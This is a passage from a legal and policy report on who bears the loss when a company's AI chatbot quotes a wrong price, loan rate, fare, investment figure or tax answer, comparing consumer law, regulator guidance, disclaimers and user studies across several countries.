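2. the conduct misleads or deceives, or is likely to.

Liability does not depend on the company's intentions or care, and the person who sues need not be a consumer. Courts judge a statement to one person by how a reasonable person in that position would have understood it. A customer who told a chatbot what to answer would therefore struggle to show that the answer was misleading.

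Section 29 forbids false or misleading statements on particular subjects when a company supplies or promotes goods or services. These subjects include prices and customers' rights and remedies, so the section covers most of the wrong figures a shop's chatbot is likely to give. A statement about the future, such as "your refund will arrive in May", counts as misleading unless the company had reasonable grounds for making it. A company would have trouble showing such grounds if its language model made up the date.

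Anyone who loses money because of a breach of either section can sue to recover the loss, normally within six years. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission or anyone else can ask a court for an injunction. Only section 29 carries fines. In November 2022, Parliament raised the maximum for a company to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained and, if a court can't determine the benefit, 30% of its turnover during the breach.

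In *ACCC v TPG Internet* (2013), the High Court held that TPG's advertisements were misleading even though customers would discover the full cost before signing up. TPG had advertised broadband at A$29.99 a month in large type, but sold it only with a telephone line for another A$30. The court reasoned that the low price had already drawn customers into dealing with TPG.

In another Australian case, the Federal Court in 2022 ordered the hotel comparison site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million, under penalty limits that have since been raised. Trivago presented certain offers as the best deals, but its algorithm gave weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago, and a cheaper offer was available in about two-thirds of listings. The algorithm worked as designed and earned the company money, so the fine is weak evidence of what a court would impose for an accidental wrong price.

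### One wrong price in four legal systems

Suppose a shop sells a bicycle for 1,000 in the local currency. Its chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the manufacturer will refund 300 after the purchase, bringing the price down to 700. The customer, who would otherwise have bought the same bicycle elsewhere for 940, buys it from the shop and hires a van for 60 to collect it.

In one version, the staff tell the customer on arrival that there is no cashback, and the customer drives home with an empty van. In the other, the customer pays 1,000 and finds out when the cashback doesn't arrive. The customer would have needed a van for the other bicycle too, so the reliance loss is 60 in both versions. The expectation loss in the second version is 300.

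The statement is probably misleading under all four legal systems. The table shows what the customer could recover under the consumer statutes alone, with Germany representing the EU.

| Country | Customer learns the truth before paying | Customer learns the truth after paying 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 60 if the shop was at least negligent | Probably 60 if the shop was at least negligent |
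| United Kingdom | Nothing | 1,000 for returning the bicycle, or a discount of 250 or more if the breach was more than minor |
| United States | 60 in some states, nothing in others | 60 or 300 depending on the state, sometimes multiplied |
| Australia | 60 | Probably 60 |

The British result changes most, because the redress rules apply only once the customer has made a contract or a payment. After that, redress can exceed the customer's loss. A 25% discount is more than four times what the customer lost by going to the wrong shop, because the discount depends on the price and on how serious the breach was, rather than on the loss.

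Some American states also protect only people who bought something. Pennsylvania's statute, for instance, gives a claim to a person who "purchases or leases" goods or services, so the customer with the empty van would have no claim there. For customers who did buy, some states compensate for the money lost and others for the value of what the company promised.

The Australian figure follows from *Marks v GIO Australia Holdings* (1998). A lender led borrowers to believe that its margin would stay at 1.25%, then raised it to 2.25%. The High Court awarded them no damages because they had not shown that they could have borrowed more cheaply elsewhere. The bicycle customer can claim 60 only because they could have paid 940 at another shop.

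### What the CMA expects of companies that use AI agents

The most specific official advice on chatbots comes from the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026). The CMA uses "agents" to mean AI systems that carry out tasks for a company, such as answering customers' questions and processing refunds. A company is responsible for what its agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. The CMA adds that a company may break the law if it doesn't check whether its supplier trained the system properly.

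The guidance says that before launching a chatbot, a company should decide what data it needs, tell it to respect customers' legal and contractual rights, and test it. After launch, someone with suitable experience should regularly review its answers and any complaints. The CMA expects this reviewer to check refund decisions for errors such as wrong time limits or amounts. If the chatbot keeps giving wrong information, the company should quickly change its instructions or the process around it, especially if it serves many people or vulnerable customers.

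The CMA writes that companies "must respond accurately" about prices. It allows no margin for error, although the Act forbids only false statements likely to affect the average consumer's decision. Its advice on checking is looser. It wants a "human in the loop", but its examples are regular reviews of past conversations rather than approval of each answer. A company could follow the advice on checking and still quote a wrong price that a customer acts on before the next review.

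The guidance is not binding, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it, and a court could read the Act differently. It still matters because the CMA decides which companies to investigate and can fine them without first going to court. A company that never tested its chatbot would struggle to explain why it disregarded such specific advice.

The CMA does not appear to have brought a case over a chatbot's wrong figure by early December. In October Cochrane (2026), its head of consumer protection, wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the CMA had opened 20 investigations since its new powers began in April 2025. Cochrane links only one of them to AI, an investigation into how Microsoft told subscribers about changes to their plans, including the addition of its Copilot assistant. Many of the others concern prices that companies wrote themselves. On 19 November, for example,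 the CMA (2026) provisionally found that the ticket site viagogo had failed to show buyers the total price upfront.

The CMA also intervenes without opening a case. It reported on 24 November that Meta had made its terms fairer to consumers after several weeks of talks about Muse, a personal AI agent Meta was launching in Britain. Muse acts for the customer rather than for a shop, but the CMA again took the view that existing consumer law applies. It said that terms should not surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

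### Must a shop honour the lower of two prices?

A chatbot's wrong price often contradicts a correct one on the same website. Neither UK law nor the EU directive contains a general rule that the shop must then sell at the lower price, though many shoppers believe it must. Australia and Canada prohibit the shop from selling at the higher price, but it can still refuse to sell at all.

Under section 47 of the Australian Consumer Law, a company that displays more than one price for goods must not sell them for more than the lowest. Displayed prices include those on labels, shelf signs, barcodes and catalogues, and any price represented in another way from which people could reasonably infer that it applies to the goods. A chatbot's quote for a particular bicycle seems to fit that last category. The shop could argue that a private message is not a "display" in the ordinary sense, but the definition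 doesn't require the public to see the price. No court seems to have decided the point.

If the quote does count, the customer who was told 700 and charged 1,000 has a good argument for getting 300 back. The section contains nothing about whether the customer realised the lower price was a mistake, which makes it simpler than the law of mistake. But it covers only goods, so it doesn't apply to an air fare, and the maximum fine for a company is only A$5,000.

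Canada's rule covers prices shown in fewer places, but it applies to services as well as goods. Section 54 of the Competition Act forbids a seller to charge more than the lowest of two or more prices clearly expressed on the product, on its packaging, on something attached to it, or on an "in-store or other point-of-purchase display or advertisement". A chatbot window beside the "buy" button might count as a point-of-purchase display, but one on a general help page probably wouldn't. Breaking the rule is a crime punishable by a fine of up to C$10,000 or up to a year in prison, so courts are likely to resolve doubts about the wording in the seller's favour.

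Some state and provincial laws have wider wording. Quebec's Consumer Protection Act forbids merchants to charge more than the advertised price for goods or services, though a reply to one customer might not count as an advertisement. Section 12024.2 of California's Business and Professions Code is the clearest. It makes it unlawful to charge more for a commodity than the price "then advertised, posted, marked, displayed, or quoted", and a chatbot that names a price has plainly quoted one. The word "then" probably lets the shop correct the price before the sale, so the rule mainly protects customers when the shop charges more without telling them.

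### Does existing law reach isolated errors?

Lawfare reports that supporters of rolling back AI regulation in the United States argue that general consumer law already covers the main risks. This argument is stronger for wrong figures than for most other harms from AI, because consumer statutes directly forbid false prices. The CJEU has applied the European test to one wrong digit in one message, and British regulators hold a company responsible for its chatbot as if it were an employee. A new law against wrong prices from chatbots would mostly repeat existing law.

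The objection is that a ban does little if nobody enforces it. Szabó asked his question in 2010, and the EU's highest court did not rule until 2015. The case involved a loss of €20 and a fine of €90. Few authorities would often pursue a case that long over so little money. In Britain, an enforcer that wants a court order must normally consult the company first, usually for 14 days, and the company can correct an isolated error on the first day.

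Chatbot errors are also harder to find than wrong price labels. An inspector can photograph a label, and every customer sees the same one. A chatbot may quote 700 to one person and 1,000 to the inspector who asks the same question an hour later. A customer who is wrongly told that the return deadline has passed may never discover the error, and so will not complain.

Even successful enforcement may bring customers little money. According to Cochrane, the CMA imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress between April and October 2026. Fines may give companies a reason to check their figures, but they don't compensate a customer who relied on a wrong one.

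The objection is persuasive for a mistake that happens once, but chatbot errors are less isolated than they look to each customer. If a chatbot answers a million questions a year and 2% of its answers contain a wrong number, roughly the rate in the Korean test, it gives 20,000 wrong answers a year. A regulator could treat the company's failure to check the chatbot's answers as a single practice. British law supports this because it separately forbids conduct that falls short of the skill and care consumers can reasonably expect. The CMA's advice on testing and monitoring gives some idea of what that care involves.

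A case of that kind would make the company's precautions relevant again, because the regulator would have to show that the company should have done more. A case about one false price needs no proof of carelessness. The regulator could avoid having to prove carelessness by relying on the individual false statements, but would then have to show that each was likely to affect a customer's decision.

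Customers who sue together face a similar difficulty. American courts allow a class action for damages only if the questions the customers share outweigh the individual ones. Customers can easily show this for a misprinted advertisement, but it is much harder if a chatbot told 20,000 people different things about different products. European consumer associations can also seek compensation for a group under a 2020 directive, but they too must identify what the claims have in common.

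Companies can store every chat and compare the prices the AI stated with that day's price list. A regulator that can order compensation, such as the CMA, could require a company to use these records to find and repay affected customers, including those who never noticed the mistake.

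## Which rules apply to loan costs, air fares, investments and tax?

The test under general consumer law is whether a wrong figure was likely to mislead. For some figures, lawmakers and regulators also specify how exact the figure must be, who must check it or what the company owes if it is wrong. Most of these rules are older than chatbots, and they don't always cover what a chatbot tells a customer.

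### How wrong a loan rate may be

The US Truth in Lending Act requires lenders to tell borrowers the annual percentage rate (APR), which combines interest and most compulsory fees into one yearly rate. Under the statute (OpenJurist, *15 USC 1606*), a stated APR counts as accurate if it is within one-eighth of a percentage point of the correct one. The regulation (eCFR, *Determination of annual percentage rate*) allows a quarter of a point for irregular loans, such as those paid out in several stages.

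Suppose a lender charges 9% interest on a $10,000 loan over 36 months and keeps $200 of the money as a fee. The borrower receives $9,800 and repays $318 a month. The APR is the yearly rate *r* at which the payments are together worth $9,800 on the day of the loan:

9,800 = 318/(1 + *r*/12) + 318/(1 + *r*/12)² + … + 318/(1 + *r*/12)³⁶

The APR works out to 10.39%, so with a margin of one-eighth of a point, any stated APR from 10.27% to 10.51% counts as accurate. A chatbot that answers "10.3%" is within the margin, but one that gives the 9% interest rate as the APR is off by about eleven times the margin. A loan with a true APR of 9% would cost the borrower about $229 less over the three years, while an error of one-eighth of a point amounts to about $21.

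Mortgage lenders are allowed a larger error in the rate they state, because a tolerated error in the total cost of the loan can carry over into the rate. In an official example in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1026.22*, any stated rate from 8.50% to 9.25% is acceptable.

A lender that misstates an APR by a tenth of a percentage point has not broken the Act. Contract law is stricter about small errors, so the shop would probably be bound by its €950 quote for the €1,000 bicycle.

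### A defence for lenders that check

A lender whose error exceeds the margin can owe the borrower's loss, a further sum set by statute and legal fees. It can still escape liability under section 1640(c), which TRAC, a research centre, reproduces online. The lender must prove that:

1. the violation was not intentional;
2. it resulted from a genuine error; and
3. the error occurred even though the lender maintained "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid any such error".

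National Mortgage Professional's *Unintentional TILA Violations* (2015) explains that the permitted errors include miscalculations, computer malfunctions and programming errors, but not mistakes about what the law requires.

Courts have insisted on real procedures for avoiding violations. In *Teel v. Thorp Credit Inc of Illinois* (OpenJurist), the lender offered some evidence that it had tried to avoid them, but the trial judge found that no such procedures were clearly in effect, and the appeals court agreed. Debt collectors have the same defence under a separate statute. In *Owen v. I.C. System*, a collector had relied on its client to supply correct amounts. The collector won at first, but a federal appeals court reversed the ruling (Hull, 2011).

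If a language model miscalculates an APR or copies the wrong one, the error seems to meet the first two conditions. The objection that the model worked as designed is weak here too, because the listed errors are only examples and a clerk's mistake in typing a rate isn't a malfunction either.

The third condition is harder to meet. A general AI policy is not specifically aimed at wrong rates. The lender would have a much stronger case if ordinary software calculated the APR and a second program checked every rate in the chatbot's replies against it and blocked any mismatch. If a wrong rate still got through, perhaps because the chatbot wrote it out in words, the lender could show that it had a procedure designed to catch that kind of error.

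The exclusion of legal mistakes could also cause trouble. In *Lowery v. Finance America Corporation*, an older North Carolina case, a lender's paperwork overstated its legal claim on household goods that the borrowers might acquire later. The court limited the defence to clerical, arithmetic and similar errors.

Suppose the chatbot in the example says 9% because it left out the $200 fee. If the lender told it to ignore such fees, wrongly believing that the law didn't count them, the lender made a legal mistake and has no defence. If the instructions were correct and the model skipped the fee anyway, the error looks clerical. The case is hardest when the lender left the model to work out which fees count. A court could reasonably treat that error as a legal mistake too, because delegating the question to software instead of an employee should not leave the lender better off.

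The regulation has a separate rule for a faulty calculation tool that the lender used in good faith. Once the lender discovers the error, it must promptly stop using the tool for disclosures and notify the CFPB in writing. This rule suits a defective APR calculator connected to a chatbot but fits the language model itself poorly. A model that gets one rate in a thousand wrong may have no specific fault to report, and the lender would have to stop using it for disclosures altogether.

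Lenders can also benefit from checking figures after disclosing them. A lender that discovers its own error has 60 days to tell the borrower and adjust the account, provided the borrower has not already sued or complained in writing. The adjustment must ensure that the borrower pays no more than the disclosed figures imply. If the lender had disclosed 9% in the example, it would have to reduce the payments by about $229 in total. This would cover the borrower's full expectation loss, and the lender would avoid the additional damages.

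Few liability rules reward a company so directly for checking. Banks have a similar incentive for debit cards and electronic transfers, because *15 USC 1693m* (OpenJurist) contains nearly the same defence.

### Is a chat reply a loan disclosure?

These rules matter only if the Act regulates the chatbot's statement, and often it doesn't. For an ordinary instalment loan, the lender must give the borrower the required figures in writing before the borrower is committed. If that document shows an APR of 10.39%, the lender has made the required disclosure correctly, even if its chatbot gave a figure of 9% an hour earlier.

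The reply might instead count as an advertisement. A chatbot that tells everyone "personal loans from 9% APR" is probably advertising. But the CFPB's official commentary excludes cost estimates for individual consumers and messages about negotiating a particular loan from the definition of an advertisement. Much of what a lender's chatbot would write falls into those two categories.

The regulation also requires lenders to state the APR in spoken answers to questions about the cost of credit. For credit cards and other revolving credit, CFPB's *Comment for 1026.14* applies the one-eighth margin to both advertisements and spoken answers. This rule seems to cover voice chatbots, but probably not text chatbots, since their answers aren't spoken even if they contain the same words.

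Borrowers can't sue under the Act over an advertisement, so a misled borrower may have to rely on the general ban on deceptive practices or on negligent misrepresentation. If the loan papers were correct, the lender could then argue that the borrower knew the true rate before signing. But the lender could not use its procedures defence against a federal claim of deception, because such a claim doesn't depend on how careful the company was. The strongest incentive to check therefore applies to the formal paperwork and may not apply to the chat.

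### Mistaken air fares

American airlines may not raise the price of a ticket after the customer has bought it. This rule, *Prohibition on post-purchase price increase* in the eCFR, was still in force in August 2026. The Department of Transportation announced in 2012 that the rule protected people who had bought a ticket at a mistaken fare. The department generally made airlines honour such fares, and it regarded contract terms that let an airline cancel the tickets as unfair and deceptive.

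The department changed its approach in May 2015. By then, travel blogs could spread word of a mistaken fare so quickly that an airline could sell thousands of tickets before correcting it. That February, a currency error on United Airlines' Danish website had produced very low fares, and some buyers falsely gave a Danish billing address to get them. The department took no action when United refused to honour the fares.

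Under the Department of Transportation's *Enforcement Policy Regarding Mistaken Fares*, an airline can now cancel the tickets if it:

1. proves that the fare was a mistake; and
2. refunds the fare and repays reasonable expenses that customers can document and that they incurred in reliance on the ticket.

Suppose an airline's chatbot sells a $480 ticket for $120, and the passenger books a non-refundable hotel room for $200. The airline can cancel the ticket if it pays the passenger $320 for the fare and the hotel. It does not owe the $360 the passenger would have saved. This compensates the passenger for reliance loss, as German law does, except that airlines must also reimburse customers who should have noticed the error.

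The Department of Transportation described the policy as temporary, pending a final rule on mistaken fares, but it still seems to apply more than eleven years later. In April 2026 the department's consumer page, *Buying a Ticket*, still set out the policy, using the example of a $1 first-class ticket from New York to Dubai. In July the department's *Enhancing Flexibility of Air Fare Price Advertising* (2026) proposed withdrawing nine guidance documents, and the 2015 notice was not among them.

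The policy covers only completed purchases. If the chatbot quotes $120 but the booking page charges $480, the airline has not raised the price after a sale. Another rule requires any advertisement or solicitation that states a fare to give the full price, including taxes and compulsory charges. A chatbot that quotes a fare without the taxes would probably break it. The July proposal would relax the rules on how prominently the total must appear, but airlines would still have to state it. Neither rule would have helped Jake Moffatt, because the chatbot he used got the refund terms wrong, not the fare.

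Passengers depend heavily on the department because federal law prevents them from using many state consumer statutes against airlines. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that states can't apply their consumer laws to fare advertising. Three years later, in *American Airlines v. Wolens*, it confirmed that passengers can still sue for breach of contract. But *A stunning reversal for airline consumer rights*, a consumer advocate's article from mid-2026, reports that the department had not fined any airline for a consumer protection violation that year and had forgiven nearly $28 million in earlier fines.

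Under the mistaken-fare policy, an airline owes the same refund and expenses no matter how thoroughly it tested its chatbot or what other precautions it took. Precautions save the airline money only by preventing mistaken sales or stopping them sooner.

### What investment firms must supervise

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American securities brokers, bars its members from making false or misleading statements to customers and requires them to supervise their messages. *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) confirms that members are responsible for their messages whether a person or an AI system wrote them. FINRA can therefore discipline a broker for supervising its chatbot poorly even if no customer received a wrong figure.

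In December 2025, FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) added a section on generative AI. The section creates no new rules, but it suggests that firms test their systems for accuracy, store prompts and answers, record which model version they used, and have people regularly check the output for errors. The report's chapter *Communications with the Public* advises firms to supervise chatbot conversations and keep records of them as existing rules require. It also recommends verifying the data that customers see in mobile apps.

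How much review a chatbot's message needs depends on how many people receive it, according to FINRA's answers to common questions. A written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a "retail communication", which a qualified supervisor must generally approve before use. Messages to 25 or fewer are "correspondence", and the firm can review a selection of them afterwards. Standard chatbot answers that reach more than 25 retail investors a month are likely to be retail communications, according to Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*.

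This distinction works badly for language models, which can word each reply differently. Read literally, it might require approval for one scripted answer but not for 10,000 generated answers that each went to one customer. Yet a supervisor could check the scripted answer in a minute, and it is far less likely to contain an unnoticed wrong figure.

In July 2026 FINRA proposed letting firms decide which retail communications need approval in advance, based on risk factors such as the product's complexity and whether the message recommends an investment. A firm that did not review everything beforehand would have to train its staff, monitor the messages and keep evidence that it followed its procedures. The ban on false statements would not change. The proposal would remove the odd incentive to use generated answers instead of scripted ones, but it would leave firms to judge how risky their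 own chatbots are. FINRA took comments until 11 September.

European regulators also hold the firm responsible. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority reminded investment firms that their management remains responsible for decisions made with AI tools, and it named chatbots as one such use. EU law requires information for clients to be fair, clear and not misleading, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority applies the same standard.

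Since 2023, British firms have also had to communicate in a way that helps retail customers make informed decisions, and to test their communications where appropriate. Testing whether customers understand a message won't necessarily reveal a wrong figure, because "the annual fee is 0.2%" is clear even if the fee is 1.2%. The firm would also have to compare the answer with its list of fees.

An American investor who acted on a wrong figure usually has to claim compensation in arbitration and show, for example, negligent misrepresentation, because FINRA's supervision rules do not themselves provide it. A British customer can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay what the ombudsman considers fair.

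### Tax software and the taxpayer's signature

American taxpayers who use tax software still sign the return, declaring under penalty of perjury that it is correct to the best of their knowledge. They owe the tax that the law requires, even if the software calculated a different amount. If they were negligent, they may also owe a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax.

Taxpayers can avoid the penalty by showing that they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. People who gave a competent human adviser all the facts and followed the advice often succeed. The US Tax Court has been less sympathetic to people who blame software, partly because the result depends on what they entered, but in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011) it excused a taxpayer who had made an isolated data-entry mistake. A chatbot probably wouldn't count as a competent adviser, though a court might accept that an inexperienced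 taxpayer acted reasonably in trusting a chatbot sold for tax help.

Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, has long guaranteed that it will pay any penalty and interest that result from a calculation error in the program, and H&R Block has made a similar promise. Suppose the program deducts $5,000 too much for a customer who pays tax at 22%. The customer underpays by $1,100 and may later face a $220 penalty plus interest. The guarantee covers the penalty and interest but not the $1,100, which the customer would have owed anyway, so in this case it roughly matches the reliance loss.

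The guarantee is less suited to wrong answers that change what the customer does. Someone might withdraw $5,000 from a retirement account because the software's chatbot wrongly says the withdrawal is tax-free. The $1,100 in tax is then part of the loss, because the customer would otherwise have left the money in the account. The company could even refuse to pay the penalty, arguing that the program calculated correctly from what the customer entered and that the chatbot's advice was not a calculation.

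Two tests suggest that this gap could matter, although both predate the current models. In March 2024 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked the two companies' assistants 16 questions. TurboTax's assistant gave wrong or unhelpful answers to more than half, and H&R Block's to about 30%. In July 2025 the software company Column Tax asked language models to complete simplified federal returns, and the best model got fewer than a third right.

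A tax company can avoid most errors of the second kind by connecting its chatbot to its ordinary calculation program. But the errors in Fowler's test were in advice, and a company that guarantees only its calculations has little reason to check the chatbot's advice.

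## Does a warning that the AI may be wrong shift the loss to the customer?

Many company chatbots display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." Suppose a British broadband company's chatbot displays this warning and tells a prospective customer that moving the connection to a new address costs £20. The listed price is £120. The customer plans to move in the spring and signs up, although a rival with the same monthly charge would have moved the connection for £60. The expectation loss is £100 and the reliance loss is £60. The company cites the warning and refuses to pay either amount.

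If the customer sues for negligent misrepresentation, the company can argue that the warning made it unreasonable to rely on the figure. The customer need not have agreed to the warning, because it is one of the circumstances that bear on whether relying on the figure was reasonable. But a reasonable customer must have been able to notice the warning, understand that it applied to this figure, and check the figure without much trouble.

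If the customer or a regulator relies on a consumer statute, the company can argue that the warning kept the answer from being misleading. It can argue this even though the figure is false, because under the European and British tests false information must also be likely to affect a decision. The argument works only if an average consumer who reads "£20" next to the warning would treat the figure as provisional and not rely on it when deciding whether to sign up.

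Finally, the company can try to exclude its liability by contract. The exclusion must be part of the contract, cover this kind of loss and be allowed under the rules on unfair terms. The warning "AI can make mistakes" fails because of its wording, which describes the chatbot without stating who bears the loss. The company needs a term stating that it accepts no liability for the chatbot's answers, or an entire-agreement clause. An entire-agreement clause states that the written contract contains everything the two sides agreed, which excludes anything the chatbot told the customer beforehand.

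### Do customers have to double-check?

In *Moffatt*, Air Canada relied on a link to the correct refund rule rather than on a warning. Rivers saw no reason why customers should compare two parts of one website, and no way Moffatt could have known which part was accurate.

An airline could accept Rivers's point about what Moffatt could have known and still argue that its customer was careless, if its chatbot carried a notice reading "This chat can be wrong about fares. If the fare page differs, the fare page is correct." That notice would have told Moffatt which source to trust. The airline would have more trouble explaining why customers should have to check at all, when it published both versions of the rule itself.

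In Hamm, the beauty clinic argued that its chatbot's false claims about two doctors could not have affected anyone's decision, because people know that AI answers contain errors and would also look at the doctors' accurate profiles on the website. The judges replied that consumers are not generally known to fact-check chatbots. They said many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people, but they cited no studies for this. They added that the clinic probably would not have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted the answers.

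That last argument proves less than the judges thought, because a company might install a chatbot to save on staff even if half its customers checked the answers. But it does show why the defence is awkward. The more customers accept the chatbot's answers instead of telephoning, the more the company saves, yet its defence is that they were unreasonable to rely on those answers.

The Hangzhou court, by contrast, treated the warnings as evidence that the developer had taken care. According to CTILS, the warnings appeared on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places in the app.

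Even under this ruling, a general notice isn't enough for professional questions that involve the safety of people or property. For those, the court expects a conspicuous warning at the appropriate time and place. A later court might put a question about the cost of a mortgage in that category, and then a line on the welcome page wouldn't be enough.

The rulings differ largely because of where the customer could find a better answer. The user in Hangzhou asked a general chat app about a university's campuses, when the university's own website was obviously a better source, and the user even consulted it. Moffatt asked Air Canada about its own refund rule. No source on that rule is more authoritative than the airline, so a warning to check the answer only sends customers back to the same company.

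Neither Air Canada nor the clinic pointed to a warning in the chat window, so their defeats don't settle what happens when a company's own chatbot displays a clear and specific warning.

### What people do with warnings

The judges in Hamm assumed that consumers don't generally know AI answers need checking. Surveys suggest that regular users do know, but don't check consistently. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). In the previous 30 days, 81% had received an answer they knew was inaccurate. Almost 95% said they checked answers some of the time, 1.4% said they always did, and 3.9% said they never did.

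Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. About 70% were students, and three-quarters came from computing or engineering, so they probably understand the technology better than most customers do. Two-thirds agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, but only 52% ticked numbers as something they always verify. People who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say they checked (the correlation was 0.01), so a company can't assume that a customer who distrusts its chatbot verified anything.

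People may overstate how often they act sensibly, and experiments that record behaviour give a less favourable picture. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026), who inserted plausible false information into a language model's answers and logged how 77 people used them for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. The people who relied most on the model copied whole paragraphs, and accepted false information even after hesitating over it. In a 2025 experiment on choosing a car, participants reported a more satisfying experience with a language model than with ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate.

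General warnings seem to change little. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), the standard notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Bo and colleagues (2025) gave 400 people a language model's advice on logic problems and on estimating numbers from images, and tested three measures, including a permanent disclaimer. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some conditions, but generally did not help people tell wrong advice from right. A customer who reacts this way to a warning will also reject some correct prices.

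Blanchard and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found better results for more specific cues. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given links to sources, which make checking easier. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. But most studies record only whether people followed the wrong answer, so it is often unclear whether they ignored the warning or took it seriously but failed to find the mistake.

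Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one mock conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions included a label showing how confident the AI was, or icons for its sources. These slightly changed how people judged the answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether a label would lead anyone to check a price list.

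Nearly all of this research concerns general chatbots or laboratory tasks. Customers might trust a company's own chatbot more, because it carries the company's name and the company may advertise it as reliable. But they might check its answers more when their own money is at stake, since 39% of respondents in the American survey said important subjects prompted them to check. Until someone measures this, a court has little basis for assuming that a customer who saw a general warning would have checked the price.

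### Disclaimers and entire-agreement clauses

If a warning doesn't make the customer's reliance unreasonable, the company may still invoke its contract terms. Under the European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the two sides' rights to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally remains in force. An ambiguous term takes the meaning most favourable to the consumer.

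An annex lists terms that may be unfair, and several entries come close to chatbot disclaimers. They include terms that:

- limit the company's obligation to honour commitments made by its agents;
- make its commitments depend on a particular formality; or
- unduly restrict the evidence available to the consumer.

A clause saying that no price from the chatbot counts until an employee confirms it by email would fall under the entry on formalities. A company could object that the entry on agents doesn't cover a chatbot because a chatbot is legally a tool. But consumers would then have less protection when dealing with a machine than with an employee, which is hard to justify. The list is also only indicative, so a court can apply the general test instead.

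The directive applies to contract terms, and a banner in a chat window may not be one. If it isn't, it also doesn't exclude any liability by contract. A clause between the company and its customer doesn't stop a regulator or a consumer association from acting over a misleading practice, because the regulator and the association didn't agree to it.

The CMA's July 2026 guidance, *Unfair contract terms*, explains that British law goes further by also covering notices, meaning any communication intended for consumers to see or hear. A banner warning that the AI may be wrong must therefore be fair. The penalties for an unfair term or notice can be as high as those for a misleading practice. In separate advice on AI agents, the CMA tells companies to disclose that customers are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, but it does not suggest that disclosure excuses a wrong price.

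For services, the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* gives customers a stronger right. Under section 50, anything said or written to a consumer about the service, by the company or on its behalf, becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to sign up. If a court attributes the chatbot's answer to the broadband company, the customer can insist on paying £20 for the move and so avoid the full expectation loss of £100. The customer doesn't have to show that the chatbot made an offer or that the company was careless, though the company might still plead mistake. According to the Act's official notes, the section deals with traders who make a statement, don't comply with it and then argue that it was never part of the contract.

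Section 57 prevents the company from excluding this liability, so an entire-agreement clause would not help it. The CMA was wary of such terms even before the Act. Pinsent Masons quotes older guidance that a term limiting a business's obligations for what its employees or agents say "may be considered unfair". Osborne Clarke's summary of CMA guidance lists entire-agreement clauses next to terms that let a company change the contract at will.

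Under section 50, however, the statement is subject to anything that qualified it and that the company communicated "on the same occasion". The banner was on the screen alongside the £20, so the company could argue that it qualified every figure in the chat. The better reading is that a qualification changes the content of the statement, as in "£20 if you move within the same city". A customer who reads that the AI may be wrong still has no figure other than £20. If a general warning were enough, any company could escape section 50 by adding one to everything, and section 57 would achieve very little. The company would have a much stronger argument if the reply itself linked to the price list and said that the list prevails.

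These sections cover only services, so a customer who received a wrong price for a bicycle would need another claim.

Disclaimers are probably most effective under American law. The United States has no general statute on unfair terms in consumer contracts. Courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but they usually require both an unfair bargaining process and a harsh result. Contracts also commonly include entire-agreement clauses, which work with the parol evidence rule that neither side can use earlier statements to contradict a complete written contract. If the broadband contract included the £120 fee and such a clause, an American customer would probably lose a contract claim based on the £20 figure. The clause would not normally block a fraud claim, but state courts disagree about whether it blocks a claim for negligent misrepresentation.

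Liability under statutes against deception is harder to avoid with a warning. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, for example, voids any waiver of its protections. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, fine print might not be enough to correct a misleading claim. A prominent and specific notice could still help a company, because a practice is deceptive only if the consumer interpreted it reasonably.

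A warning might also help a company against a claim of unfairness, which requires an injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, because a customer given a link to the correct price could have avoided the loss by clicking it. But as Gillis and colleagues explain, a harm counts as avoidable if it follows from a free and informed choice, and a customer who believes a wrong price is not well informed.

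### Customers who know better, and leading questions

A customer who knows that a figure is wrong will usually lose the dispute with or without a warning, so warnings matter more when the customer only suspects an error. Few people would doubt a £20 moving fee just because of a banner about possible errors. But if the chatbot quotes £20 and then £120 a minute later, the customer already has good reason to check the price list, and the banner adds to it.

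The court in Hamm did not decide the issue of leading questions because it considered the questions in that case neither tendentious nor suggestive. Yet one of them asked whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, so it contained the false claim and invited a yes. A customer can evidently ask whether a specific claim is true without losing protection.

Many honest questions assume something false. A passenger who asks "How long after my flight can I claim the bereavement discount?" assumes that the discount can be claimed after the flight. A language model may accept the false premise, as ChatGPT did with the £25,000 Isa allowance. The company should bear this risk, because people ask about rules when they don't know them. A company that expects questions about refunds can also test its chatbot with false premises before launch.

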